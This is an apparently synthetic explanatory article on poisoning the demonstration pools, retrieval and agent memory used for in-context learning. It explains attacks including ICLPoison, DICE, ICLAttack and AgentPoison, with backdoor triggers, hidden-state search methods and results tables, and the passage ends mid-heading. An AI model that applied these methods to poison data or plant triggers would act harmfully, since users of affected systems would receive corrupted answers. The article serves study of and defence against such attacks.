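# Poisoning the example pools and retrieval used for in-context learning

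## What is a demonstration pool, and how do its entries reach the model?

In-context learning lets a language model do a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Each example, an input paired with an output, is called a demonstration. Early systems used the same few demonstrations for every query. Many now store a collection of them, called the demonstration pool, and retrieve the entries that best suit each query. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 22 papers on such systems. An attacker poisons a pool by adding crafted entries or altering existing ones, so that they end up in the prompt and change the model's answers without any change to the model itself.

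### From pool to answer

Take a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It might send a model this prompt:

> Decide whether each review is positive or negative.
>
> Review: The jokes fall flat and the plot drags. Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: I would happily watch it again. Sentiment:

The first line is the instruction, the next two are demonstrations, and the last is the query with a blank where its output should go. The model continues the text, most likely with "positive". Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, write the general form as

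$$P = I \oplus \pi(x_1, y_1) \oplus \dots \oplus \pi(x_k, y_k) \oplus \pi(x_{\text{test}}, *)$$

Here $I$ is the instruction, $(x_i, y_i)$ are the input and output of one demonstration, $\pi$ is the template that adds words such as "Review" and "Sentiment", and $\oplus$ joins texts end to end. In a classification task, the answer is the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given $P$.

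Now suppose the program has a pool of 10,000 labelled reviews and room for four in the prompt. When a user submits a query, a selection rule, the procedure that chooses $k$ demonstrations for a given query, returns four entries. The program puts them into the template, adds the query at the end and sends the text to the model. The other 9,996 entries do not affect this answer, and the user usually does not see the four that were selected.

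Gao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?*, distinguish task-level demonstrations, which stay the same for every query, from instance-level demonstrations, which the system chooses for each query. If the demonstrations are fixed, an attacker's poisoned entry affects every query when it is in the fixed set and none otherwise. Any entry in the pool can be selected for each new query if the system uses instance-level demonstrations.

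The order of the examples also matters. Gao and colleagues got better results in most cases when they placed the most similar examples at the end of the prompt, next to the query. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models tended to predict answers that appeared near the end. The entry ranked most similar to the query may therefore also get the most influential position in the prompt.

### How selection rules choose

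The simplest rule is to draw entries at random. Each entry then has a $k/N$ chance of reaching the prompt, where $N$ is the size of the pool, and an attacker cannot improve that chance by changing what the entry says. For the reviews above, the chance is one in 2,500. The largest pool that Gao and colleagues used held 164,923 Java methods with comments, so four random draws would give each entry a chance of about one in 41,000.

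Other rules rank the pool by similarity to the query, using a program called a retriever. BM25, a long-established text-search formula, scores word overlap, taking into account how often the query's words occur in an entry and how long the entry is. For the query "I would happily watch it again", BM25 would score "I could never watch it again" highly, because the two share most of their words, and "A film to return to with pleasure" poorly. Luo and colleagues note that BM25 doesn't account for meaning, though they also describe it as a standard baseline that often helps.

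Embeddings address that weakness. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings lie close together. An encoder $E$ turns the query $q$ and each stored input $x$ into vectors, and the retriever computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q, x) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(x)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \, \lVert E(x) \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors. In two dimensions, a query at (0.6, 0.8) and an entry at (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.96, while the same query and an entry at (−0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0. The $k$ entries with the highest scores are the query's nearest neighbours, and they go into the prompt. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) uses both BM25 and cosine retrieval as comparison methods, with eight demonstrations per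 query.

Similar examples may not be helpful, so some researchers train a retriever to find helpful ones. In the usual procedure, as Luo and colleagues describe it, a language model first scores each candidate demonstration $d$ by $p(a \mid d, q)$, the probability that the model gives the correct answer $a$ to query $q$ when $d$ is in the prompt. High-scoring candidates become positive training examples, and low-scoring ones become negative examples. Training then moves the query's embedding towards its positives and away from its negatives. Because scoring a large pool takes a lot of computation, a smaller model often does the scoring instead of the one that will answer the queries.

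Most of these systems choose each of the $k$ entries independently, which can fill the prompt with near-duplicates. Two variants avoid this. One sorts the pool into $k$ clusters and takes the best match from each. The other picks one demonstration, adds it to the query and searches again with the combined text. Developers accept the added complexity of retrieval because it generally improves accuracy on clean data.

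### Selection looks at inputs, but outputs come along

*Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) gives the selection step in a form that makes a weakness easy to see:

$$C_q = \text{TopK}_{(x_i, y_i) \in D} \; s(x_q, x_i)$$

The score $s$ compares the query's input $x_q$ with each entry's input $x_i$. The score does not depend on the output $y_i$, but $y_i$ enters the prompt along with $x_i$, and the model may copy that output. If someone changes the label of a stored review from negative to positive, the review keeps the same rank for every query.

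Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, often use the same arrangement. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a memory of past requests and their solutions. The retriever compares the new request only with the stored requests, and the solution to each matching request goes into the prompt as a demonstration.

Some of the systems that Luo and colleagues surveyed, however, embed the whole demonstration, including its output. *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that trained retrievers pick examples whose outputs, as well as their inputs, resemble those of the test case. In such systems a false output could change an entry's rank, so an attacker has less freedom to choose the input and output separately.

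### Where pools come from and who can write to them

Many pools are public datasets, often built from material that people posted online. One collection that Gao and colleagues used holds 87,136 pairs of code and comments from 9,732 Java projects on GitHub, each with at least 20 stars. Another holds 2,889 pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Anyone with an account can post on either site. The star threshold makes it somewhat harder for an attacker to get material into the GitHub collection, and anything posted to either site after the data was collected won't be in the dataset.

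A second source is the system's own users. Where no labelled data exist, some developers take incoming queries, have a language model answer them and add the results to the pool. According to Luo and colleagues, the most common quality filter has the model answer several times and keeps the most frequent answer. This checks whether the model's answers agree, but not why somebody submitted the query. Other systems in their survey store human feedback, which lets users influence the outputs as well as the inputs.

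Developers can also take a collection from a third party. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker with partial access to a memory hosted by an outside retrieval service, or to an unchecked knowledge base. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches passages of text rather than demonstrations. They list Wikipedia editors, people who run websites, and insiders at a company with a private database as people who might have similar access. They also cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

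The last source is an agent's record of its own experience. An outsider may not need access to the store to poison it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can only place content in web pages, emails or documents that the agent reads. The agent then writes the harmful entry itself. In *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can likewise add text to a single tool result but can do nothing after that.

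### What the attacker is after

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides poisoning attacks by goal. The survey is mostly about training data, but the division also applies to demonstration pools.

An untargeted attack lowers accuracy overall, so the review classifier mislabels more reviews of all kinds. This type of attack is the easiest to notice because routine accuracy tests will detect it.

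A targeted attack affects only particular queries. Zou and colleagues give the example of a false answer about whether a certain company faces bankruptcy. An operator who tests the system on other questions will find nothing wrong.

A backdoor attack ties a chosen answer to a trigger, a word or phrase that activates the attack when it appears in a query. Chen and colleagues, for example, tried to make a driving agent stop suddenly whenever the trigger appeared and drive normally otherwise. Unlike the other two kinds of attack, a backdoor attack requires the attacker to have some way of getting the trigger into a query.

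### Two conditions and their product

Whatever the attacker's goal, a poisoned entry works only if the selection rule picks it and the model then follows it. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and point out that the two can conflict. For example, a text identical to the target question is very easy to retrieve but contains no false answer. To solve this, they wrote each malicious passage in two parts, one for each condition. A demonstration already has two parts, so the conflict is milder in a demonstration pool.

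As a formula,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{selected}) \times P(\text{effect} \mid \text{selected})$$

where the second factor is the chance that the attack works on those occasions when a poisoned entry is in the prompt. If the selection rule picks a poisoned entry for 90% of queries and the model follows it half the time, the attack succeeds on 45%. Chen and colleagues report poisoned entries retrieved in 82% of cases and end-to-end success in 63%, at a poison rate (the share of the pool's entries that are poisoned) below 0.1%. Dividing one by the other suggests that the model did what the attacker wanted in about 77% of the cases in which retrieval succeeded. That is a rough figure, since both numbers are averages over several agents.

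The formula treats selection as yes or no, although a prompt with three poisoned entries may do more harm than a prompt with one. It also assumes that nothing goes wrong when no poison is present. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) has data on both points, again for passages rather than demonstrations. In its experiment, a program altered passages after retrieval, so selection played no part. Among questions that the model had answered correctly from clean text, the alteration fooled it on 35.7% with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. The last value rests on only 105 cases, with a confidence interval from 51.5% to 92.0%. In 418 further cases the program tried to alter a passage but found nothing to edit, and the rate there was 0.4%, so the model rarely went wrong without the attack in this experiment.

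### Why "attack success rate" has several meanings

Researchers use this one phrase for quantities that are not comparable. Yu and colleagues define it as the relative loss of accuracy:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

A review classifier whose accuracy drops from 90% to 50%, which is chance level, has an attack success rate of 44% on this definition, even though the attacker didn't obtain any particular answer. Studies of triggers define success differently. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), which studies a backdoor in the model's weights, measures whether the model outputs the target class on inputs with the trigger, along with its accuracy on clean inputs.

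| Source | What "attack success" refers to | Conditions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Accuracy lost, as a share of clean accuracy | Both, when the poison is in the pool |
| Zou and colleagues | Share of target questions that receive the attacker's answer | Both |
| *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* | Target class on inputs with the trigger | Effect only |
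| Dash and colleagues | Malicious content enters the agent's memory | Neither; this comes before selection |

Success rates described in the same words can measure different things, depending on the set-up. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), the attacker builds the demonstrations directly in the prompt. Selection is then certain, so any success rate measures only how often the demonstrations have the intended effect once they are in the prompt. That rate is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed if the attacker first had to get an entry selected from a large pool.

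Some papers use the term inconsistently. The abstract of *AgentPoison* reports an average attack success rate above 80%, while its introduction reports 82% for retrieval and 63% from start to finish, and only the 63% covers both conditions.

Papers also define "retrieval success rate" differently. Chen and colleagues count a retrieval as successful when at least one retrieved entry is poisoned. Yang and colleagues measure the share of later sessions in which at least one retrieved memory contains the planted text, whether word for word, rephrased or in part. Dash and colleagues measure how often poison that had already entered memory later influenced behaviour. They report averages of 50.46% for writing to memory and 41.05% for later influence, so multiplying the two suggests that about a fifth of attempts succeeded at both steps.

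For agents, the attack's success rate also depends on whether one counts runs or sessions. Yang and colleagues measure both the share of runs in which the attack works in at least one later session and the share of all later sessions in which it works. A run with one success in 20 later sessions counts as a full success in the first measure, but as one success out of 20 in the second.

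## What makes a poisoned example harmful once it has been selected?

Once selected, a poisoned example does harm only if it affects the model's response. An attacker can pair an unchanged input with a wrong output, which is called label flipping, or change the input and keep the output correct, which is called clean-label poisoning. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that changing a few words in each example did far more harm than assigning labels at random, even though a wrong label makes an example plainly false.

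### Wrong labels

As a baseline for their own attack, He and colleagues replaced the label of every example in the pool with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels, then put five randomly chosen examples into each prompt. On SST2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, the accuracy of Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, fell from 88.6% to 82.1%. Falcon-7B, another open model, lost 0.7 points and GPT-4 lost 2.6.

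This is partly because, with two classes, a random label is correct half the time. Five demonstrations then have 2.5 correct labels on average, and all five are wrong in only about 3% of prompts. The model has also learned a good deal about film reviews before it is given any demonstrations. Even a mislabelled example shows that the input is a review and that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", which may be most of the information the model needs.

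With four classes, three quarters of random labels are wrong, and the damage can be much larger. Llama2-7B fell 29.5 points, from 73.1% to 43.6%, on Emo, a set of Twitter messages in four emotional categories. It lost 16.2 points on AG, a set of news articles in four topics. Its loss was less than 7% only on SST2, although He and colleagues describe the loss from random labels as less than 7%. The number of classes doesn't fully explain the size of the loss. Falcon-7B lost 20.4 points on Cola, a two-class task about whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, but only 8.5 on Emo. Across all five datasets, Llama2-7B lost an average of 14.4 points with random labels, and GPT-4 lost 4.2.

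These figures probably understate the harm an attacker could do by changing labels alone. An attacker would make every label wrong, and could do so consistently, for example by swapping positive and negative throughout. The examples would then form a coherent but reversed task instead of noise. The effect may also differ when the system retrieves the entries most similar to the query, which the section on retrieval by similarity covers.

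### Shifting the model's hidden states

A wrong label has another drawback for the attacker, which is that anyone who reads the entry can see the error. He and colleagues designed an attack, ICLPoison, that leaves every label alone. It changes at most five words, characters or tokens in the input of each example. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words into which a model divides text.)

The attack exploits how a model represents a task. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector for every token. The model uses the vectors for the last token of the prompt to predict what comes next. He et al. call these vectors the hidden states, and cite earlier research in which the vector from certain middle layers held a compressed version of the task shown in the demonstrations. If an altered example moves these vectors far enough, the model may fail to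 infer the task even though all the labels are correct.

Before building their attack, He, Xu and colleagues (2024, preprint of *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*) added random noise directly to the hidden states of Llama2-7B while it classified SST2 reviews. Accuracy fell more when they disturbed every layer than when they disturbed only the layer that best represented the task, so the attack tries to change the hidden states at all layers at once.

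Let $h_l(x)$ be the hidden state at layer $l$ when the prompt contains the original example $x$, and $h_l(x')$ the hidden state when the prompt contains the altered version $x'$. The shift at that layer is

$$d_l(x, x') = \left\lVert \frac{h_l(x)}{\lVert h_l(x) \rVert_2} - \frac{h_l(x')}{\lVert h_l(x') \rVert_2} \right\rVert_2$$

Dividing each vector by its length makes layers with large and small values comparable. The result is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. For the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) it is about 0.28. The attacker then looks for

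$$\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} \; \min_{1 \le l \le L} \; d_l(x, x')$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes to $x$. The inner minimum picks out the layer that moved least. Suppose that one change shifts three layers by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, while another shifts them by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first scores 0.1 and the second 0.3, so the search prefers the second.

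To meet this objective, the attacker pushes the hidden states away from where they would normally be, in whatever direction is easiest. The objective doesn't specify a wrong answer, so the attacker relies on this shift to lower accuracy. The attacker doesn't need the victim's queries, because a stand-in query fills the last place in the prompt during the search.

The search is greedy, meaning it settles one change at a time. In the synonym version, a program deletes each word in turn, measures how far the hidden states move, and selects the five words with the largest effect. For the first of these, it tries a list of similar words, keeps the one that gives the highest score, and goes on to the next. With ten candidates per word, this would take 50 trials, compared with 100,000 to test every combination, but it may miss the best combination. The character version works the same way on single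 characters, and the third version appends up to five tokens to the text.

With Llama2-7B and SST2, making five synonym replacements took an average of 343 seconds per example, and adding five tokens took 571 seconds. Poisoning a thousand entries with synonyms would take about 95 hours on similar hardware. The attacker can do all of this before changing the pool.

### Results when the whole pool is poisoned

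He and colleagues tested the attack on eight models and five classification datasets: SST2, Cola, Emo, AG and Poem, which contains lines of verse in three sentiment classes. Six of the models were open: Llama2-7B, two sizes of Pythia, Falcon-7B, GPT-J-6B and MPT-7B. The other two, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, were available only through OpenAI's API. In the main experiment, every entry in the pool was poisoned, so all five demonstrations in each prompt were poisoned too. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

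| Model | Dataset (classes) | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | SST2 (2) | 88.6 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| Llama2-7B | Cola (2) | 63.8 | 55.5 | 15.3 | 22.7 | 13.6 |
| Llama2-7B | Poem (3) | 62.9 | 51.4 | 18.1 | 23.3 | 17.2 |
| Llama2-7B | Emo (4) | 73.1 | 43.6 | 11.9 | 17.5 | 12.7 |
| Llama2-7B | AG (4) | 73.2 | 57.0 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
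| GPT-4 | SST2 (2) | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5 | 86.1 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4 | Cola (2) | 85.8 | 82.1 | 73.1 | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4 | Poem (3) | 72.4 | 63.8 | 56.7 | 60.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4 | Emo (4) | 84.9 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4 | AG (4) | 90.4 | 87.3 | 83.2 | 83.1 | 84.7 |

The other open models fell to similar levels, the lowest being 9.6% for MPT-7B on Emo. On every open model, synonyms and added tokens did more harm than character changes. He and colleagues suggest that changing a character usually disturbs the meaning less than changing a word.

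GPT-4 lost 10.6 points on average with synonyms, compared with 4.2 with random labels. The smaller models lost far more. He et al. describe GPT-4 as particularly sensitive to character changes, but their results give little support for this. Of the three versions, character changes had the least effect on SST2, Cola and Poem, and had the most on Emo and AG by only 0.2 and 0.1 points.

Fewer changes also have a large effect. Llama2-7B's accuracy on SST2 was 70.1% with one synonym per example, 52.9% with two, 39.1% with three, 26.4% with four and 18.5% with five.

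The attacker doesn't need to know how the victim builds the prompt. With the same poisoned examples in three different templates, accuracy on SST2 stayed between 17.9% and 18.5%. Changing the number of demonstrations from five to three gave 14.3%, and changing it to seven gave 19.3%. Accuracy was 17.4% when the system chose the most similar examples instead of random ones. That last figure doesn't show whether similarity helps the attacker, because the pool contained no clean examples to choose instead.

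### Accuracy below guessing

Accuracy on SST2 falls as the number of changed words increases, and ends at 18.5%. The task has two equally common classes, so guessing would be right half the time. If poisoned demonstrations merely taught the model nothing, accuracy should level off near 50%.

Two things could explain this result. The model may have reversed the labels, calling good reviews negative and bad ones positive. Or it may often have produced text that was neither label and been marked wrong. He et al. let each model generate text with its default settings, so answers outside the list of labels were possible. Neither the preprint nor the published version gives a rule for scoring such answers.

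The pattern across datasets suggests that low accuracy comes from invalid answers rather than consistently reversed labels. With synonyms, Llama2-7B's accuracy is between 11.9% and 18.5% on all five datasets, even though guessing would give 50%, 33% or 25% depending on the dataset. If the valid answers were guesses among equally common classes, between 46% and 69% of all answers would have to be invalid. Invalid answers would also be less surprising than a consistent reversal because the objective pushes hidden states away from their normal position without favouring the opposite label.

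One result is hard to explain by invalid answers. He et al. also tried contextual calibration, which corrects a model's bias towards particular labels, but accuracy on poisoned SST2 was still only 19.2%. The technique usually adjusts the probabilities of the permitted labels and picks the highest, so it can't give an invalid answer. If He et al. used it this way, the model chose the wrong label about four times out of five. Counting how many outputs matched one of the two labels would show whether the errors were wrong labels or invalid answers.

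A program that expects "positive" or "negative" can reject anything else, so a burst of invalid answers would expose the attack at once, while a wrong label in the correct format would go unnoticed. Until we know which kind of failure occurred, the fall to 18.5% is good evidence that the attack disrupts the task, but weak evidence that it makes a model give plausible wrong answers.

### Poisoning part of the pool

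An attacker seldom controls every entry, so He et al. mixed poisoned and clean examples at several poison rates, again using Llama2-7B, SST2 and five random demonstrations. They reported the following accuracies, in per cent:

| Poison rate | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 73.2 |
| 20% | 87.5 | 67.1 | 70.8 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 84.6 | 46.3 | 50.1 | 43.5 |
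| 100% | 82.1 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |

Accuracy on clean data was 88.6%. The text attacks lowered it by 11.1 to 15.4 points at a 10% poisoning rate and by 17.8 to 22.7 points at 20%. In the preprint, He and colleagues reported smaller losses for the same model and dataset, over 7% at the 10% rate and 15% at the 20% rate. The main results, with the whole pool poisoned, are the same in both versions. A change in set-up may explain some of the difference, since the preprint describes altering a random part of the existing data and the published version describes mixing poisoned data into clean data. It is safer to say that a 10% rate lowers accuracy by between 7 and 15 points.

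The first few poisoned demonstrations in a prompt appear to do the most harm. At a 10% poisoning rate, a prompt with five random demonstrations contains half a poisoned one on average, and synonyms lower accuracy by 13.0 points. At 100%, it contains ten times as many, but the loss is only a little over five times as large, at 70.1 points. At the 10% rate, about 41% of prompts contain at least one poisoned demonstration (the next section explains the formula). If the other prompts kept their normal accuracy, the affected ones lost about 32 points on average. Four out of five affected prompts contained only one poisoned demonstration, so a single one can do considerable damage even alongside four clean ones.

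Random labels had almost no effect at these rates, lowering performance by half a point at 10% and 1.1 points at 20%. When an attacker could alter only a small part of a two-class pool and the system picked examples from it at random, changing text was much more effective than assigning random labels.

### Transfer to other models

The search needs the model's hidden states, which a company that sells access to a model doesn't reveal. The attacker can instead run the search on a surrogate model whose hidden states are accessible, and hope that the poison also works on the target. He and colleagues used Llama2-7B as the surrogate for all their tests on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so the GPT-4 rows above measure how well the poison transfers.

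The same poisoned examples kept most of their effect when transferred to the other open models. Falcon-7B's accuracy on SST2 fell from 83.8% to 37.7% with synonyms, compared with 20.1% when the search used Falcon-7B itself. MPT-7B's fell from 89% to 29.8%, compared with 20.4%.

He and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more vulnerable to transferred poison. This is true when the open models are compared with OpenAI's, but not among the open models themselves. Pythia-2.8B, the smallest, lost 38.0 points on SST2 with synonyms, while the larger MPT-7B lost 59.2.

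Falcon-7B and GPT-4 both received poisoned examples that the search had tuned to Llama2-7B, but Falcon-7B lost 46.1 points and GPT-4 lost 13.6. Transfer alone can't explain that difference. GPT-4 may rely less on the demonstrations for a task it already does well, or it may cope better with damaged text.

The experiment was published in 2025 but used older models. GPT-J dates from 2021, and GPT-4 and the other open models date from 2023. The comparison between GPT-4 and the smaller models suggests that a current model would lose less accuracy on simple classification, but this is an extrapolation from two OpenAI models. It may not hold for unfamiliar tasks, where the model has little information besides the demonstrations.

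### How noticeable the changes are

He and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible and limit them to five words to keep them so, but five is a lot for a short text. It is at least a third of the average SST2 sentence, which has 14.8 tokens, and nearly half of the average Cola sentence, which has 10.4. The changes would be harder to notice in an average AG article, which has 62.4 tokens.

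The synonyms are also imprecise. The program looks for words with similar embeddings, but words that appear in similar contexts can have similar embeddings without meaning the same thing. In one published example, "crude" oil becomes "coarse" oil. Five such replacements in a short review could weaken or even reverse its sentiment, making the original label wrong. Some of the apparent effectiveness of clean-label poisoning may therefore come from mislabeled examples.

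Automatic checks, such as perplexity, had mixed success. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. He and colleagues calculated it as the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a higher score means less natural text. On SST2, clean examples averaged 5.48, while poisoned examples averaged 6.66 with synonyms, 7.45 with changed characters and 7.75 with added tokens. The synonym average is fairly close to the clean one, which suggests that a filter strict enough to remove the synonym examples would also remove many genuine entries. The averages alone don't show how many of each a given threshold would catch.

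The published version adds tests with writing tools. Microsoft Editor found 2.72 spelling errors per 100 words in clean text and 2.68 in text with synonyms, but 7.25 in text with changed characters and 10.08 in text with added tokens. Grammarly gave a similar ranking. An automatic typo corrector raised accuracy to only 23.7% for text with synonyms, 35.8% for text with changed characters and 41.4% for text with added tokens.

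Rewriting the examples helped more. When GPT-4 paraphrased the poisoned SST2 examples, Llama2-7B's accuracy rose from 20.4% to 80.2% for added tokens, from 26.8% to 60.2% for character changes and from 18.5% to 52.1% for synonyms. Paraphrasing clean examples lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. Paraphrasing more than halved the loss from synonym attacks, from 70.1 points to 31.0, although He et al. conclude that these attacks largely survive it. Even so, 52.1% is hardly better than guessing. Paraphrasing preserves meaning, so it easily removes stray tokens at the end of a sentence but carries over a word that has changed the meaning.

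### Renamed variables in code

An attacker can change an example's text while keeping its label correct more reliably with program code than with film reviews. Renaming a local variable throughout a function doesn't affect what the function does, so a function with a security flaw still has the flaw, and the label "defective" remains correct. Rewording a film review always leaves more doubt about whether the meaning has changed.

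*Demonstration Attack against In-Context Learning for Code Intelligence* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents DICE, an attack based on this principle. The attacker supplies a tool or service advertised as finding good demonstrations for programming tasks. Most of the time it does, retrieving the stored examples most similar to the user's code. But when the code contains a keyword the attacker chose in advance, the tool alters the demonstrations before passing them on.

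The alteration is again a greedy search, but DICE aims to cause an error on the user's actual query, whereas ICLPoison disturbs the model in general in the expectation that errors will follow. DICE ranks the variables in a demonstration by how much the model's output depends on them and proposes plausible new names. It then tries these names one at a time together with the query, and stops when the model's answer flips.

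Ge and colleagues ran the classification tests on two 2023 code models, StarChat-β and CodeLlama-7B. The tests covered defect detection (whether a C function contains a vulnerability) and clone detection (whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing). The highest success rate in these tests was 50.02%, for StarChat-β on defect detection with five demonstrations. The rate was 21.55% with one demonstration and 40.12% with three. Each additional demonstration gives the attacker more variables to rename.

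The paper defines the attack success rate as the proportion of cases that the model gets wrong because of the attack, but the reported figures don't always fit that definition. For StarChat on clone detection with five demonstrations, the reported success rate is 40.78%, but accuracy fell by 64.86 points. The accuracy figures are easier to interpret. In the defect detection test with the 50.02% success rate, accuracy fell from 60.31% to 14.55%.

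This too is far below chance, but it is less puzzling than the SST2 result because the search tries to change the answer to each query separately, and can make a correct answer wrong without the model learning a reversed rule. StarChat scored 49.46% on the same task with no demonstrations, so the altered ones were much worse than none. The attacker needs repeated access to the model. A success took an average of 1.31 trials with one demonstration and 113.90 with five.

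Ge and colleagues also tested a version that does not depend on the user's query. It searches for names that work across a random set of queries on CodeLlama, and the attacker then uses the resulting demonstrations on other models. This is closer to poisoning a pool, where the attacker has to write the entry before anyone asks a question. Its effect was smaller. With three demonstrations, GPT-4-turbo's average score on three measures of text similarity fell by 24.18% for describing Java code and 4.60% for describing Python code. GPT-3.5's score fell by 12.98% and 3.51%, respectively. (The paper's discussion attributes the 24.18% drop to Python, but its results list it under Java.)

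Filters for detecting tampered text did little against the full attack. ONION, which removes words that make a text less natural, reduced the attack's success rate on StarChat from 50.02% to 49.11%, and STRIP reduced it to 42.34%. Both worked better when the prompt held only one demonstration, where ONION cut the success rate from 21.55% to 11.81%.

### Correct examples that carry a trigger

ICLPoison is untargeted, but a clean-label attack can also be a backdoor. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* presents such an attack, ICLAttack. Suppose the attacker wants a review classifier to answer "negative" on command. The attacker adds the same short sentence to several negative reviews and leaves their labels unchanged. Each example is still labeled correctly, but the added sentence now always appears with the label "negative". When a positive review contains that sentence, the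 model follows the pattern and labels the review "negative".

The prompts in these experiments held about 10 to 12 demonstrations, four to six of which contained the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class when the trigger is present. On SST2, the attack success rate for OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, was 99.78%. The model's accuracy on queries without the trigger was 91.27%, compared with 91.16% with clean demonstrations.

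In a control experiment with the trigger in the query but not in any demonstration, OPT-6.7B gave the attacker's answer in only 2.64% of cases, which shows that the demonstrations are responsible for the attack's effect. Invalid answers can't inflate these figures, because the program picks the most probable of the permitted labels. The results are therefore better evidence than ICLPoison's that correctly labelled examples can make a model choose a particular wrong answer.

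The pattern has to be easy for the model to pick up. The attack success rate for OPT-6.7B was 99.78% with the trigger sentence at the end of the examples and the query, 36.19% with it at the beginning, and 19.80% with it in random positions. Across five sizes of OPT, the success rate averaged 94.25% with a trigger sentence and about 52% with a rare word instead. It also rose quickly with the number of poisoned examples and stayed above 90% once there were more than four.

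Larger models were not clearly safer. The rate was 85.15% for OPT-30B, 98.24% for OPT-66B and 86.58% for Falcon-180B. These models date from 2022 or 2023. The paper also reports 92.67% for GPT-4 on a summarisation task, but there the attacker changed the examples' outputs and added biased instructions, so that result is not evidence about clean labels.

Defences that rewrite text had uneven results. Translating the input into German and back left the attack's average success rate for the OPT models at 93.64%. Rebuilding the syntax of each sentence reduced it to 67.65%, but also lowered accuracy on clean queries by 12.59 points. Adding more clean demonstrations instead reduced the attack's success rate to 83.67% without reducing accuracy.

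In a variant of the attack, the trigger is the wording of the template, so the user's query needs no added text. This variant averaged 96.03% on the OPT models, but only someone who controls the template can use it.

ICLAttack and DICE both assume an attacker who can do much more than add entries to a pool. In DICE, the attacker sees the query, chooses the demonstrations and edits them before they reach the model. In ICLAttack, the poisoned demonstrations are certain to be selected, as the previous section noted. An attacker who can only write to a pool has to get four to six matching examples selected together. If a system drew 12 demonstrations at random from a pool that was 10% poisoned, only about 2.6% of prompts would contain four or more poisoned ones.

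## How many poisoned entries does an attack need?

The number depends mainly on how the system selects demonstrations. If it draws them at random, the attacker needs a sizeable share of the pool to affect many queries. If it retrieves each query's nearest neighbours, a few well-placed entries can fill the prompt for one query, but an attack on many queries still takes hundreds of entries.

### Random selection

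Suppose that poisoned entries make up a share $p$ of the pool and the system draws $k$ demonstrations at random. Each draw returns a clean entry with probability $1-p$. When the pool is much larger than $k$, the draws are almost independent, so all $k$ entries are clean with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that the prompt contains at least one poisoned demonstration is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

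The expected number of poisoned demonstrations is $kp$. Dividing by $k$ gives the expected poisoned share of the prompt, which is simply $p$.

With five demonstrations per prompt, 4.9% of prompts contain at least one poisoned demonstration at a 1% poison rate, 41% do at a 10% rate, and 67% do at a 20% rate. Poisoned majorities of three or more demonstrations are much rarer, occurring in fewer than 1% of prompts at a 10% rate and about 6% at a 20% rate.

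At a 10% poisoning rate, going from three demonstrations to eight raises the chance of including at least one poisoned demonstration from 27% to 57%, but the average poisoned share stays at 10%. Longer prompts are therefore riskier if a single poisoned demonstration can cause the harm, but not obviously riskier if the harm depends on the poisoned share.

The number of poisoned entries needed to reach a given poison rate also depends on whether the attacker alters existing entries or adds new ones. Adding takes more entries because it makes the pool larger. To reach 10% in a pool of 10,000 clean reviews, an attacker must alter 1,000 of them or add 1,111 new ones. To reach 50%, the attacker must alter 5,000 or add 10,000.

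### One poisoned demonstration or a larger share

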